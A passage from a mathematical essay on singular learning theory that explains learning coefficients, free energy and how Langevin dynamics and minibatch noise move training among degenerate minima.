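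The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin. It is at most $\varepsilon$ where $|w_1w_2|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, $w_2$ can take any value up to 1 if $w_1\le\sqrt\varepsilon$, and any value up to $\sqrt\varepsilon/w_1$ otherwise. The area of the four quarters together is

$$V(\varepsilon)=4\left(\int_0^{\sqrt\varepsilon}1\,dw_1+\int_{\sqrt\varepsilon}^1\frac{\sqrt\varepsilon}{w_1}\,dw_1\right)=4\sqrt\varepsilon+4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log\frac{1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}=4\sqrt\varepsilon+2\sqrt\varepsilon\,(-\log\varepsilon)$$

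For small $\varepsilon$ the second term is larger, so $\lambda=1/2$, $m=2$ and $c=2$ at the origin. Elsewhere on the axes only one factor vanishes, and the loss behaves like a single square, with $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. The volume therefore scales with the same exponent at the origin as elsewhere on the axes, but has an extra logarithmic factor at the origin.

The same calculation for $w_1^4w_2^2$ replaces $\sqrt\varepsilon/w_1$ with $\sqrt\varepsilon/w_1^2$ and gives an area of $8\varepsilon^{1/4}-4\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The first term dominates, so $\lambda=1/4$ at the origin.

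| Loss | Area where the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ | At $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ | At $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ | $\lambda$ at the origin | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | $4\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | $4\sqrt\varepsilon+2\sqrt\varepsilon\,(-\log\varepsilon)$ | 0.22 | 0.0041 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $w_1^4w_2^2$ | $8\varepsilon^{1/4}-4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.76 | 0.080 | 1/4 | 1 |

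In the last loss, $\lambda$ also differs between the two lines of solutions. Away from the origin, the loss is roughly $b^2w_1^4$ near a point $(0,b)$ on the line $w_1=0$, so $\lambda=1/4$ there. Near a point $(a,0)$ on the line $w_2=0$, it is roughly $a^4w_2^2$, so $\lambda=1/2$. At a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the low-loss area along the part of each line between 0.5 and 1 is about 0.0117 for $w_1=0$ and 0.0002 for $w_2=0$. Every point on both lines has zero loss, so this landscape is a convenient test of whether a training algorithm moves towards lower $\lambda$.

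The number of directions with nonzero curvature bounds $\lambda$. Each such direction adds 1/2. Each remaining direction adds at most 1/4 if the loss is smooth, because at a minimum a zero second derivative forces the third derivative to be zero too, so the loss rises no faster than a fourth power. Granziol estimates that at least 96% of the Hessian's eigenvalues are at or near zero for VGG-16, which has 16 million weights. If those eigenvalues were exactly zero and the loss were smooth, $\lambda$ would be at most about 4.2 million, roughly half the 8 million of a nondegenerate minimum.

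### Losses that are not products

When a loss is a product of powers, its exponents give the learning coefficient directly. For most other losses, mathematicians first find coordinates that turn the loss into such a product. Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that these coordinates exist if the loss is analytic, meaning a convergent power series describes it near every point.

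The method works on $w_1^2+w_2^2$ too. Put $w_1=u$ and $w_2=uv$. The loss becomes $u^2(1+v^2)$, and the factor $1+v^2$ is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent. But these coordinates squeeze the whole line $u=0$ into a single point, and a small patch $du\,dv$ covers an area of only $|u|\,du\,dv$. The formula for $\lambda$ has to include that factor. If the loss contains $u_j^{2k_j}$ and the volume factor contains $|u_j|^{h_j}$, then

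$$\lambda=\min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}$$

and $m$ is the number of coordinates that tie for the minimum. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, gives the rule in this form. Here $h=1$ and $2k=2$, so $\lambda=1$, the same value as the disc gave. Because $h_j$ and $k_j$ are whole numbers, $\lambda$ is always a fraction.

Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, analyzes a small neural network with three weights whose loss above the minimum is $(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$. Substituting $a=u_1$, $b=u_2$ and $c=u_1u_2(u_2u_3-1)$ turns this into $u_1^2u_2^4(1+u_3^2)$, with a volume factor of $|u_1u_2^2|$. The first coordinate gives $(1+1)/2=1$ and the second gives $(2+1)/4=3/4$. This substitution doesn't cover every point near the minimum, so the full calculation needs others, but they don't give a lower value.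 The network therefore has $\lambda=3/4$, half the value of $3/2$ for a nondegenerate minimum with three weights.

The algebra needed to calculate the learning coefficient becomes very hard for larger models. Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet calculated the coefficient for any deep nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near a solution.

### Why a change of coordinates leaves λ alone

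Lau and colleagues prove the invariance in a few lines. Suppose new coordinates $u=\phi(w)$ describe the same networks, so that corresponding points have the same loss. The low-loss volume in the new coordinates is

$$\tilde V(\varepsilon)=\int_{L(w)-L(w^*)\le\varepsilon}|\det D\phi(w)|\,dw$$

where $\det D\phi$ is the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches small volumes. If $\phi$ and its inverse are both smooth, this factor stays between two positive numbers $c_1$ and $c_2$ near the solution, so

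$$c_1V(\varepsilon)\le\tilde V(\varepsilon)\le c_2V(\varepsilon)$$

Multiplying a function by a bounded factor can't change the power of $\varepsilon$ or the power of the logarithm, so $\lambda$ and $m$ stay the same. Only $c$ changes, and with it the volume at a fixed tolerance. For example, if $u_1=10w_1$ in the first loss, the disc becomes an ellipse with an area of $10\pi\varepsilon$, which is ten times larger at every tolerance but still proportional to $\varepsilon$.

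The proof also requires the inverse to be smooth. Replacing a weight $w$ with $u^3$ gives the same set of functions, and each $w$ corresponds to one $u$. But the inverse is a cube root, whose slope at zero is infinite, so no finite $c_2$ exists. The loss $w^2$ becomes $u^6$, and $\lambda$ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Two parameterisations of the same set of functions can therefore have different learning coefficients.

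The invariance also holds only at interior points of the allowed region, which is the case *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) covers. At the boundary, the constraints can change $\lambda$. Suppose the loss is $w_1^2$ but the weights must satisfy $0\le w_2\le w_1$. The low-loss region at the origin is then a triangle of area $\varepsilon/2$ rather than a strip, so $\lambda$ is 1 instead of 1/2.

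### What the invariance costs

The two-weight network from the previous section has the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, which is zero along the curve $w_1w_2=1$. In the coordinates $u=w_1w_2$ and $v=w_1$, the loss becomes $(u-1)^2$, a straight valley. For positive weights, the change of coordinates and its inverse are smooth, so $\lambda=1/2$ at every point of the curve. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, describes the local coefficient as half the codimension of the solution set. The codimension is the number of independent directions that lead out of the set, which is one everywhere on this curve.

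Curvature, by contrast, is much higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). The low-loss strip is about $0.20\sqrt\varepsilon$ wide at the first point and $1.41\sqrt\varepsilon$ at the second, so the constant $c$ for a small ball of fixed size is about seven times larger at (1, 1).

$\lambda$ is the same at all these points, as a good measure of generalisation should be, because they all compute the same function. But their curvature differs, and curvature helps determine where gradient descent can settle, so $\lambda$ misses a difference that matters for the selection claim. If SGD moves along the curve towards balanced weights, a preference for low $\lambda$ can't explain why.

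$\lambda$ also cannot distinguish between solutions that compute different functions if each has a full-rank Hessian. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that the coefficient of every such minimum is half the number of weights, however steep or shallow the minimum is. Only the constant, which depends on curvature, distinguishes them.

### From volume to free energy

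The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before normalisation:

$$F=-\log\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}\,dw$$

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior mass. The volume law gives its leading terms if we treat the loss as a fixed function and the prior as constant near the solution. Let $L_0$ be the loss at the minimum. A factor of $e^{-nL_0}$ comes out of the integral, which gives the term $nL_0$. Now sort the weight settings by how far their loss exceeds $L_0$. Those with an excess between $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon+d\varepsilon$ fill a volume $dV(\varepsilon)$, and each contributes $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. Integrating by parts and then writing $\varepsilon=t/n$ gives

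$$\int e^{-n\varepsilon}\,dV(\varepsilon)\approx\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,V(t/n)\,dt\approx c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,t^{\lambda}\,dt$$

The second step uses the volume law, with $-\log(t/n)$ close to $\log n$ when $n$ is large. The last integral is a number that doesn't depend on $n$. Taking minus the logarithm of the whole expression gives

$$F\approx nL_0+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant}$$

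The factor $e^{-t}$ is tiny unless $t$ is small, so most of the contribution comes from weight settings with an excess loss of around $1/n$. With a million examples, the tolerance is about one millionth.

This shortcut ignores that the training loss depends on which examples were drawn. Watanabe's theorem accounts for this. Its formula has the same leading terms, with $L_0$ measured on the training data at the best possible weights, and a remainder that varies from sample to sample but whose distribution converges as $n$ grows.

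### Curvature as a constant

At a nondegenerate minimum, the low-loss ellipsoid has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$, where $\det H$ is the Hessian's determinant. Putting that volume through the same derivation gives the classical approximation:

$$F\approx nL_0+\frac d2\log n+\frac12\log\det H+\text{constant}$$

The determinant is part of $\log c$, so curvature contributes a fixed amount to the free energy, while the effect of the coefficient of $\log n$ grows with every additional example. The table gives the factor by which each kind of difference changes a region's posterior mass when the loss is equal.

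| Difference between two regions | 1,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples | 1,000,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ lower by 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| $m$ higher by 1 | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| $\det H$ lower by a factor of 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a million examples, $\log n$ is about 13.8, and a difference of 13.8 in free energy changes the posterior mass by a factor of a million. A determinant would have to be a trillion times smaller to have the same effect. Because the term in $\lambda$ outweighs the term in the multiplicity $m$ for large $n$, Lin ranks solutions by $\lambda$ first and uses $m$ only to break ties, counting a higher $m$ as more singular.

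The loss $w_1^4w_2^2$ shows the effect on two lines of minima, $w_1=0$ and $w_2=0$, which have the same training loss and represent the same function. With a flat prior and a million examples, the posterior puts about 19 times as much mass near the stretch of $w_1=0$ where $w_2$ is between 0.5 and 1 as near the stretch of $w_2=0$ where $w_1$ is in the same range. The ratio grows as $n^{1/4}$, so a hundred million examples would raise it to about 60.

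The classical formula fails at a degenerate minimum, where the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Lau and colleagues accept that the formula can still work when the degeneracy is very mild. Along $w_1w_2=1$, for example, dropping the zero eigenvalue and replacing $d$ with the number of nonzero ones gives the correct exponent. This correction fails for $w_1^2w_2^2$ at the origin, where the two lines of minima cross, because every eigenvalue there is zero.

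### λ and predictions on new data

The learning coefficient also helps predict how well a model generalises. Levine gives Watanabe's result that the expected error, measured as the loss above the best possible, is about $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda$ is the lowest local learning coefficient among the best solutions. The result assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true source of the data exactly, and that predictions average over the whole posterior. With ten million examples, a model with $\lambda=500{,}000$ would have an expected error of 0.05, and one with $\lambda=100{,}000$ would have 0.01.

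All the best solutions in the theorem compute the same function, so one with a low $\lambda$ predicts no better than the others. The error comes from the posterior's spread around these solutions. The formula also concerns Bayesian averaging over many networks, whereas SGD returns a single network.

A low coefficient doesn't have to mean a simple function either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight between 0 and 1 that mixes two functions:

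$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

Let $f_1$ be the identity, which returns its input, and $f_2$ a random lookup table. If the data come from $f_1$, the best weight is 1 and $\lambda=1/2$. If they come from $f_2$, the best weight is 0, the loss rises like $w^{16}$, and $\lambda=1/16$. The random table has the smaller coefficient, so it counts as simpler for this model. Using $u=w^8$ as the weight would make both coefficients 1/2, so the difference comes entirely from how the model maps its weight to functions.

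Lau and colleagues therefore concede to a critic, Skalse, that a bias towards low $\lambda$ can't by itself explain why neural networks tend to learn simple functions. They call their example contrived and conjecture that real networks are different, because their weights define an internal algorithm rather than merely interpolating between ready-made ones. Explaining generalisation by $\lambda$ would require showing that, in real networks, the functions with low coefficients also fit unseen real-world data.

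### When the formula applies

Watanabe's theorem assumes that the weights lie in a bounded region, that the prior gives the best solutions positive density, and that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights. Smoothness alone isn't enough. The function $e^{-1/w^2}$, set to zero at $w=0$, has derivatives of every order, but it stays below $\varepsilon$ until $|w|$ reaches $1/\sqrt{-\log\varepsilon}$. That distance is 0.27 when $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, and it shrinks more slowly than any positive power of $\varepsilon$, so no positive $\lambda$ describes it. ReLU networks are not analytic because a ReLU has a kink at zero. Larsson, whose results on motion among solutions also depend on analyticity, writes that non-analytic networks would need a separate theory.

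Another condition limits how much the log-likelihood varies from example to example near the best solutions. It always holds if the model can reproduce the true source exactly. If a singular model can't, as is likely for a network trained on photographs or text, the condition can fail. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

The coefficient in the theorem also describes the population loss, the average over everything the source could produce, while SGD descends the training loss. The two losses can have different exponents. Consider a linear model that predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. If the inputs vary independently, the population loss is a bowl with $\lambda=1$. With a single training example whose inputs and correct answer are all 1, the training loss is $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, which has $\lambda=1/2$ along a whole line of minima. Large networks with more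 weights than examples are in a similar position. Larsson analyses a fixed training loss instead and leaves the link between the two losses as an open problem.

Finally, the formula holds in the limit of unlimited data. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes Watanabe's theory as "inherently asymptotic" and develops a version for finite samples. Until $n$ is large enough, the constant that the theorem omits can determine which region has the most posterior probability.

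### How finite tolerance can reverse the ranking

Suppose a model has two separate regions, each a square with coordinates from −1 to 1, with equal minimum loss and equal prior density. The loss is $(w_1^2+w_2^2)/1000$ in the first region, a shallow bowl, and $w_1^2$ in the second, a steeper trough. The bowl has $\lambda=1$ and the trough has $\lambda=1/2$, so the trough must have the larger low-loss area when the loss tolerance $\varepsilon$ is small enough. That area is $4\sqrt\varepsilon$ for the trough and, once $\varepsilon$ is below 0.001, $1000\pi\varepsilon$ for the bowl.

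| | Bowl, $\lambda=1$ | Trough, $\lambda=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Area at tolerance $10^{-4}$ | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Area at tolerance $10^{-8}$ | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |
| Posterior weight with 10,000 examples | 0.31 | 0.035 |
| Posterior weight with 100,000,000 examples | 0.00003 | 0.00035 |

With 10,000 examples, the bowl has nearly nine times the posterior weight of the trough, even though the bowl's learning coefficient is twice as high. The trough has more weight once there are more than about 785,000 examples.

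In higher dimensions, the crossover can require an unrealistic number of examples, because small differences in curvature multiply across directions. Suppose one region has 100 curved directions, each with curvature 1/2, so that $\lambda=50$. Another has 98 curved directions with curvature 1 and two completely flat directions of length 2, so that $\lambda=49$. Halving the curvature widens each direction by a factor of only $\sqrt2$, but across 98 directions this multiplies the volume by $2^{49}$. At equal loss and prior density, the region with the higher coefficient holds more posterior mass until there are about $1.8\times10^{15}$ examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In real networks, $\lambda$ may differ between regions by much more than 1, which would bring the crossover closer, so the comparison depends on measured values of both curvature and $\lambda$.

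Finite tolerance can also hide the true exponent of a single solution. The loss $w^4+10^{-6}w^2$ has positive curvature at zero, so its learning coefficient is exactly 1/2. But the quadratic term is larger only when $|w|$ is below 0.001, where the loss is at most $2\times10^{-12}$. At tolerances well above that, the valley's width changes with tolerance almost as it would for $w^4$, with an effective exponent of 1/4. A posterior based on a million examples depends on losses of around one millionth, so it would give this solution almost as much weight as a truly degenerate one.

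## Mathematical evidence: noise of equal strength in every direction

The free energy formula describes how the posterior divides its mass between regions, but not how a training run moves between them. Langevin dynamics connects the two, because over a long enough run it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior mass. If noise draws any form of gradient descent towards low learning coefficients, it should do so in Langevin dynamics.

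### The long-run distribution

With very small steps, Langevin dynamics becomes a continuous motion:

$$dw=-\beta\,\nabla L(w)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB$$

The first term moves the weights downhill. The second adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $2\,dt$ to each weight over a short time $dt$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the gradient relative to the noise.

Now picture a large cloud of particles that all move by this rule, and let $p(w,t)$ be their density. The downhill term produces a flow of $-\beta p\nabla L$. The noise produces a flow of $-\nabla p$, from crowded places to emptier ones, because more particles jump out of a crowded place than into it. The density at each point changes by the difference between what flows in and what flows out, which gives the Fokker–Planck equation:

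$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot\bigl(\beta p\,\nabla L+\nabla p\bigr)$$

If $p$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$, then $\nabla p = -\beta p\nabla L$, so the two flows cancel at every point and the density stops changing. This step requires noise of the same strength everywhere and in every direction, because otherwise the second flow would not be $-\nabla p$.

With $\beta=n$ and a flat prior, $e^{-\beta L}$ is the posterior for $n$ examples. For any other prior $\varphi$, replacing $\beta L$ with $nL-\log\varphi$ gives the posterior by the same argument. A smaller $\beta$ gives what Levine calls a tempered posterior, in which the data have less weight relative to the prior.

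The argument also requires the total of $e^{-\beta L}$ over all weight settings to be finite. For the two-weight loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$ it is infinite, because the valley has infinite area, but a penalty on large weights makes it finite. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) proves that the particle's distribution converges to the one proportional to $e^{-\beta L}$ when the total is finite, and spreads out indefinitely when it is infinite. For losses whose gradient is steep wherever the loss is above its minimum, it finds that the distribution first contracts towards the minima exponentially fast, then explores them slowly, at a rate of $1/t$.

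Some accounts of SGD treat it as Langevin dynamics, including *My impression of singular learning theory* and *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, show which $\beta$ this implies. If the gradient noise had variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and the learning rate were $\eta$, then

$$\beta=\frac{2}{\eta\sigma^2}$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, $\beta$ is 2,000. Such a run would favour low $\lambda$ only as strongly as a posterior based on 2,000 examples, even if its training set had a million. Real minibatch noise varies with position and direction, so this calculation is idealised.

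### The missing mechanism

In a bounded region, the long-run distribution gives the share of time the particle spends in each part of the region. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution concentrates near the solutions with the lowest $\lambda$, but it doesn't explain what moves the particle from one solution to another.

The sceptic in the discussion of *My impression of singular learning theory* can see why SGD would move towards broad basins in general, but not what would bring it to the unusual points where several broad basins intersect. Those points are what the learning coefficient adds to older ideas about flatness. The post's author replies that the factor $e^{-\beta L}$ already accounts for the geometry, but this repeats the volume argument and doesn't answer the question.

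The gradient is zero at every point of a zero-loss set, so plain gradient descent that starts there never moves. Any pull towards more degenerate solutions must therefore come from the noise, but noise of equal strength in every direction has no preferred direction of its own.

### A valley that widens

Larsson answers the question by following the particle along the zero-loss set as $\beta$ goes to infinity. He builds intuition with a family of two-dimensional losses that includes

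$$L(w_1,w_2)=w_1^4w_2^2$$

The loss is zero on the line $w_2=0$, where $\lambda=1/2$, and on the line $w_1=0$, where $\lambda=1/4$. Suppose the particle starts at (1, 0), on the first line. Its two weights move by

$$dw_1=-4\beta w_1^3w_2^2\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_1,\qquad dw_2=-2\beta w_1^4w_2\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_2$$

The noise is equally strong in every direction and pushes $w_2$ slightly above or below zero. Either way, $w_2^2$ is positive, so by the first equation the slope pushes $w_1$ towards zero.

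When $\beta$ is large, $w_2$ moves back and forth many times before $w_1$ changes much. That makes it possible to hold $w_1$ fixed and work out the average of $w_2^2$. With $w_1$ fixed, $w_2$ sits in a quadratic bowl, and its long-run density is proportional to $e^{-\beta w_1^4w_2^2}$. This is a Gaussian with variance $1/(2\beta w_1^4)$. Putting the variance in place of $w_2^2$ gives the average drift of $w_1$:

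$$-4\beta w_1^3\cdot\frac{1}{2\beta w_1^4}=-\frac{2}{w_1}$$

The factor $\beta$ cancels because raising it makes the slope steeper but keeps the particle closer to the line, and these two effects offset each other exactly. The table shows the values along the line for $\beta=1{,}000{,}000$.

| $w_1$ | Curvature across the valley | Typical size of $w_2$ | Average loss | Drift of $w_1$ | $\lambda$ |
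|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0007 | 0.0000005 | −2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0028 | 0.0000005 | −4 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | 0.0032 | 0.018 | 0.0000005 | −10 | 1/2 |

The average loss stays the same as $w_1$ falls, so a plot of the training loss would show no progress, but the valley gets wider. At tolerance $\varepsilon$ the low-loss strip has a width of $2\sqrt\varepsilon/w_1^2$, and the slope of the logarithm of that width is $-2/w_1$, the same as the drift. The particle drifts towards the wider part of the valley, where there is more low-loss volume, because more of its random steps lead there.

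But $\lambda$ doesn't change as the particle drifts towards the origin. The drift comes from the constant in the volume law, which here depends on curvature, so the particle is moving towards flatter minima in the old sense. The same force would pull a particle along $w_1w_2=1$ towards the balanced point (1, 1), although every point on that curve has the same $\lambda$. The learning coefficient matters only when the particle reaches the other line.

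### Arrival at the second line

The expected time to reach zero can be found from $w_1^2$. The drift lowers $w_1^2$ at a rate of 4 and the noise raises its average at a rate of 2, so on average it falls by 2 per unit of time. Starting from $w_1=1$, the particle therefore takes 0.5 units of time on average to reach zero. Noise alone would also bring it to zero eventually, but the expected time would be infinite.

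Arrival times vary a lot between runs. The limiting equation is a Bessel process of dimension −1, a standard type of random motion whose arrival times have a known distribution. Half of all particles arrive within 0.21 units of time, and about 20% take longer than the average of 0.5.

The formula for the drift breaks down close to the origin, where $w_2$ no longer settles faster than $w_1$ moves, so the infinite pull at the origin exists only in the limit. The breakdown begins around $w_1=\beta^{-1/6}$, which is 0.1 when $\beta$ is a million and 0.28 when it is 2,000.

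When the particle arrives, $w_1$ becomes the fast variable and $w_2$ the slow one. Averaging over $w_1$ gives $w_2$ a drift of $-1/(2w_2)$, which also points towards the origin but is only a quarter as strong at the same distance. The particle keeps returning to the origin and passing through it, moving along the line $w_1=0$ on either side. In the limit, it never moves along the line $w_2=0$ again.

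The widths of the two valleys explain the difference. Near the origin, the valley around $w_2=0$ widens like $1/w_1^2$, which gives it infinite area, so any particle that arrives along this valley stays at the origin. The valley around $w_1=0$ widens only like $1/\sqrt{|w_2|}$, which gives it finite area near the origin, so a particle moving along it can pass through. At finite $\beta$ the particle can return to the line $w_2=0$, but it spends a shrinking share of its time there as $\beta$ grows.

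Larsson also considers equal powers, which covers $w_1^2w_2^2$, the loss another commenter gave the post's author as an example of what the learning coefficient adds. The drift is then $-1/w_1$ along one line and $-1/w_2$ along the other, and the particle stops permanently when it reaches the crossing. That point has the same $\lambda$ as the rest of the lines but a multiplicity of 2 instead of 1. The pull is much weaker here, because it lowers $w_1^2$ at a rate of 2 while the noise raises it at the same rate. Every particle still arrives eventually, and half of those that start at distance 1 arrive within 0.36 units of time. But about 2.5% take longer than 10 units, compared with 0.3% for $w_1^4w_2^2$, and the expected time is infinite. So this mechanism does bring a particle to a point where valleys cross, but it can be slow when only the multiplicity changes.

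### From the example to a general loss

For a general analytic loss, the zero-loss set can have complicated crossings and corners. Larsson divides it into parts, grouping points with the same pair $(\lambda,m)$. A bounded region contains only finitely many such pairs. He ranks one part as deeper than another if its $\lambda$ is lower or, when the two are equal, if its $m$ is higher. The solutions near any given solution are equally deep or shallower, so any edge point in the region that a part doesn't include belongs to a deeper part. Only the deepest part is certain to include all its edges there.

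Writing an equation of motion for each part would be hard, because even the Bessel processes in the example have no ordinary stochastic equation at the origin. Larsson works instead with a quantity called the Dirichlet form:

$$\mathcal E_\beta(f,f)=\int|\nabla f(w)|^2\,e^{-\beta L(w)}\,dw$$

For any test function $f$, it measures how much $f$ varies between neighbouring weight settings, with each setting weighted by the long-run density. Knowing it for every $f$ is enough to determine the motion. Larsson proves that, for each part $Z_{\lambda,m}$,

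$$\beta^{\lambda}(\log\beta)^{1-m}\,\mathcal E_\beta(f,f)\;\to\;\int_{Z_{\lambda,m}}|\nabla f|^2\,d\mu_{\lambda,m}$$

as $\beta$ goes to infinity, provided that $f$ is zero near all deeper parts and its gradient points along $Z_{\lambda,m}$. The scaling factor cancels the rate at which the low-loss volume shrinks. What remains, $\mu_{\lambda,m}$, records how that volume is spread along the part. In the example, it has density $\sqrt\pi/w_1^2$ along $w_2=0$, and the slope of its logarithm is again $-2/w_1$.

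The limit on the right is the Dirichlet form of a continuous random motion on $Z_{\lambda,m}$. The motion can leave this part only by leaving the region under study or by reaching an edge. Any edge inside the region belongs to a deeper part, where the motion can continue under that part's rule. The result suggests that the particle moves only to parts with lower $\lambda$, or with higher $m$ at equal $\lambda$, until it arrives at the deepest part it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set.

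A penalty on large weights adds a pull towards zero along each part and multiplies $\mu_{\lambda,m}$ by a Gaussian factor, but it doesn't change the division into parts.

Li, Wang and Arora had earlier proved a stronger kind of convergence for SGD near zero loss, and from it a bias towards flat minima. They assumed that the zero-loss set is a smooth surface with positive curvature in every direction leading off it. On a connected surface of that kind, $\lambda$ is the same everywhere, so their result couldn't address a preference for lower $\lambda$. Larsson's result can address such a preference because it allows the zero-loss set to have crossings.

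### What the paper leaves open

The one-way descent is inferred from Larsson's theorem, which proves only that the Dirichlet forms converge part by part, for suitable test functions. He doesn't prove that the random paths at finite $\beta$ converge to the limiting motion, or that the motions on separate parts join into a single process. He also expects, but can't prove, that $\mu_{\lambda,m}$ is infinite around every edge, the property that holds the particle at the origin in the example.

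The proof relies on noise of equal strength in every direction. Larsson says that noise whose covariance equals the Hessian is of particular interest, but his methods don't immediately cover it. The restriction matters because the structure of the noise affects the limiting motion along the zero-loss set, as Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2026) found for a broad class of noisy algorithms in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*. The proof also requires the loss to be analytic, which excludes ReLU networks.

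The theorem takes the learning rate to zero on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's results concern the population loss, which can have different learning coefficients. So a particle that reaches a point where the training loss has a low $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily have the low expected error that Watanabe's formula predicts. In the example, moving from one line to the other doesn't improve accuracy, because both lines represent the same function.

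Finally, the particle starts at zero loss. Larsson can extend the theory to connected sets of local minima, but he leaves open what happens among nearly optimal solutions, where many real training runs stop.

### Whether training lasts long enough

A long-run distribution is of little use if training ends long before the particle approaches it. How serious this objection is depends on whether the better solutions lie on the same connected zero-loss set as the starting point.

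If they do, the particle can drift to them without climbing. In the example, each step adds a variance of $\eta^2\sigma^2$ to every weight, and one of Larsson's time units adds a variance of 2, so a unit takes $2/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ steps. With $\sigma^2=0.01$, the average arrival time of 0.5 units is 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a million steps at 0.01. A run of 200,000 steps at the lower rate would cover only 0.1 units, and by the limiting formula about 17% of particles would have arrived. The time grows with the square of the starting distance. Training runs of these lengths are long but possible, although we can't tell from a two-dimensional example how the time grows in a network with millions of weights.

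If the better solutions lie on a separate zero-loss set, the particle has to climb over a barrier. Wang and Zhu calculated the average time this takes. Let $h$ be the height of the lowest pass between two separate sets of solutions, and let $\lambda$ and $m$ describe the set where the particle starts. For large $\beta$,

$$\text{average crossing time}\approx C\,\beta^{\,d/2-\lambda}(\log\beta)^{m-1}\,e^{\beta h}$$

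where $d$ is the number of weights, $C$ depends on the shape of the starting set and the pass, and one training step covers a time of $\eta$. A lower $\lambda$ means a longer stay. With $\beta=2{,}000$, lowering $\lambda$ by 1 makes the average stay about 2,000 times as long, apart from the change in $C$. In one of their two-dimensional cases, the minima form a ring, and the curvature across the ring vanishes at a single point. The factor in front of the exponential is then $\sqrt\beta\log\beta$, or about 340 at this $\beta$, whereas an isolated bowl in two dimensions has no such factor.

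This partly supports the Bayesian prediction, because noise dislodges a particle less often from a low-$\lambda$ set. But it doesn't help a particle find such a set. The time a particle takes to escape a high-$\lambda$ set still includes the exponential factor, which is about 485 million for a barrier of only 0.01 at $\beta=2{,}000$. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises $\beta$ to 20,000 and the factor to about $10^{87}$. The set where the particle starts then determines where it ends, regardless of which set has the higher posterior probability.

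For their formula, Wang and Zhu assume an analytic loss, weights that wrap around like angles, exactly two sets of solutions and a single ordinary saddle at the pass between them. The formula gives the average crossing time, and they note that finding the probability of crossing within a fixed training run requires more information about how crossing times are distributed. Extending the formula to SGD would require controlling noise that varies with the weights.

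Fast convergence is easier to prove when the loss has only one minimum. Oberman (2026), in *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics*, studied a strongly convex loss, a single bowl that curves upwards in every direction. He showed that the probability of finding the particle in a given region is at most its long-run value plus a term that shrinks exponentially with time. The minimum of such a loss always has $\lambda=d/2$, so the guarantee doesn't extend to landscapes that contain solutions with different learning coefficients.

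## Mathematical evidence: what minibatch noise does

Larsson's proof requires noise of equal strength in every direction. SGD's only noise comes from its minibatches, and near a minimum this noise is strong in steep directions and weak in flat ones. With this noise, the pull towards the more degenerate line in his example fades along the way instead of growing.

### How the noise follows the curvature

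Suppose a model with output $f(w,x)$ fits all $n$ training examples exactly at the weights $w^*$, so the squared loss is zero there. Each time SGD uses an example, it adds a fresh random number $\xi$, with mean zero and variance $s^2$, to the correct answer. The loss on that example becomes $(f-y_i-\xi)^2$, and its gradient at $w^*$ is $-2\xi\,\nabla f_i$. The random numbers are independent, so for a batch of $B$ examples the gradient has the covariance matrix

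$$C=\frac{4s^2}{B}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The Hessian of the loss without label noise is

$$H=\frac2n\sum_i\Bigl[\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\mathsf T}+(f_i-y_i)\nabla^2f_i\Bigr]$$

The second term vanishes at $w^*$ because every error $f_i-y_i$ is zero. That leaves

$$C=\frac{2s^2}{B}\,H$$

The variance of the noise in any direction is therefore $2s^2/B$ times the curvature in that direction. With $s=B=1$, the variance is 4 in a direction with curvature 2, 0.04 in one with curvature 0.02, and zero in one with zero curvature. At the minimum, the curvature is zero both in a perfectly flat direction and in one where the loss rises like $w^4$.

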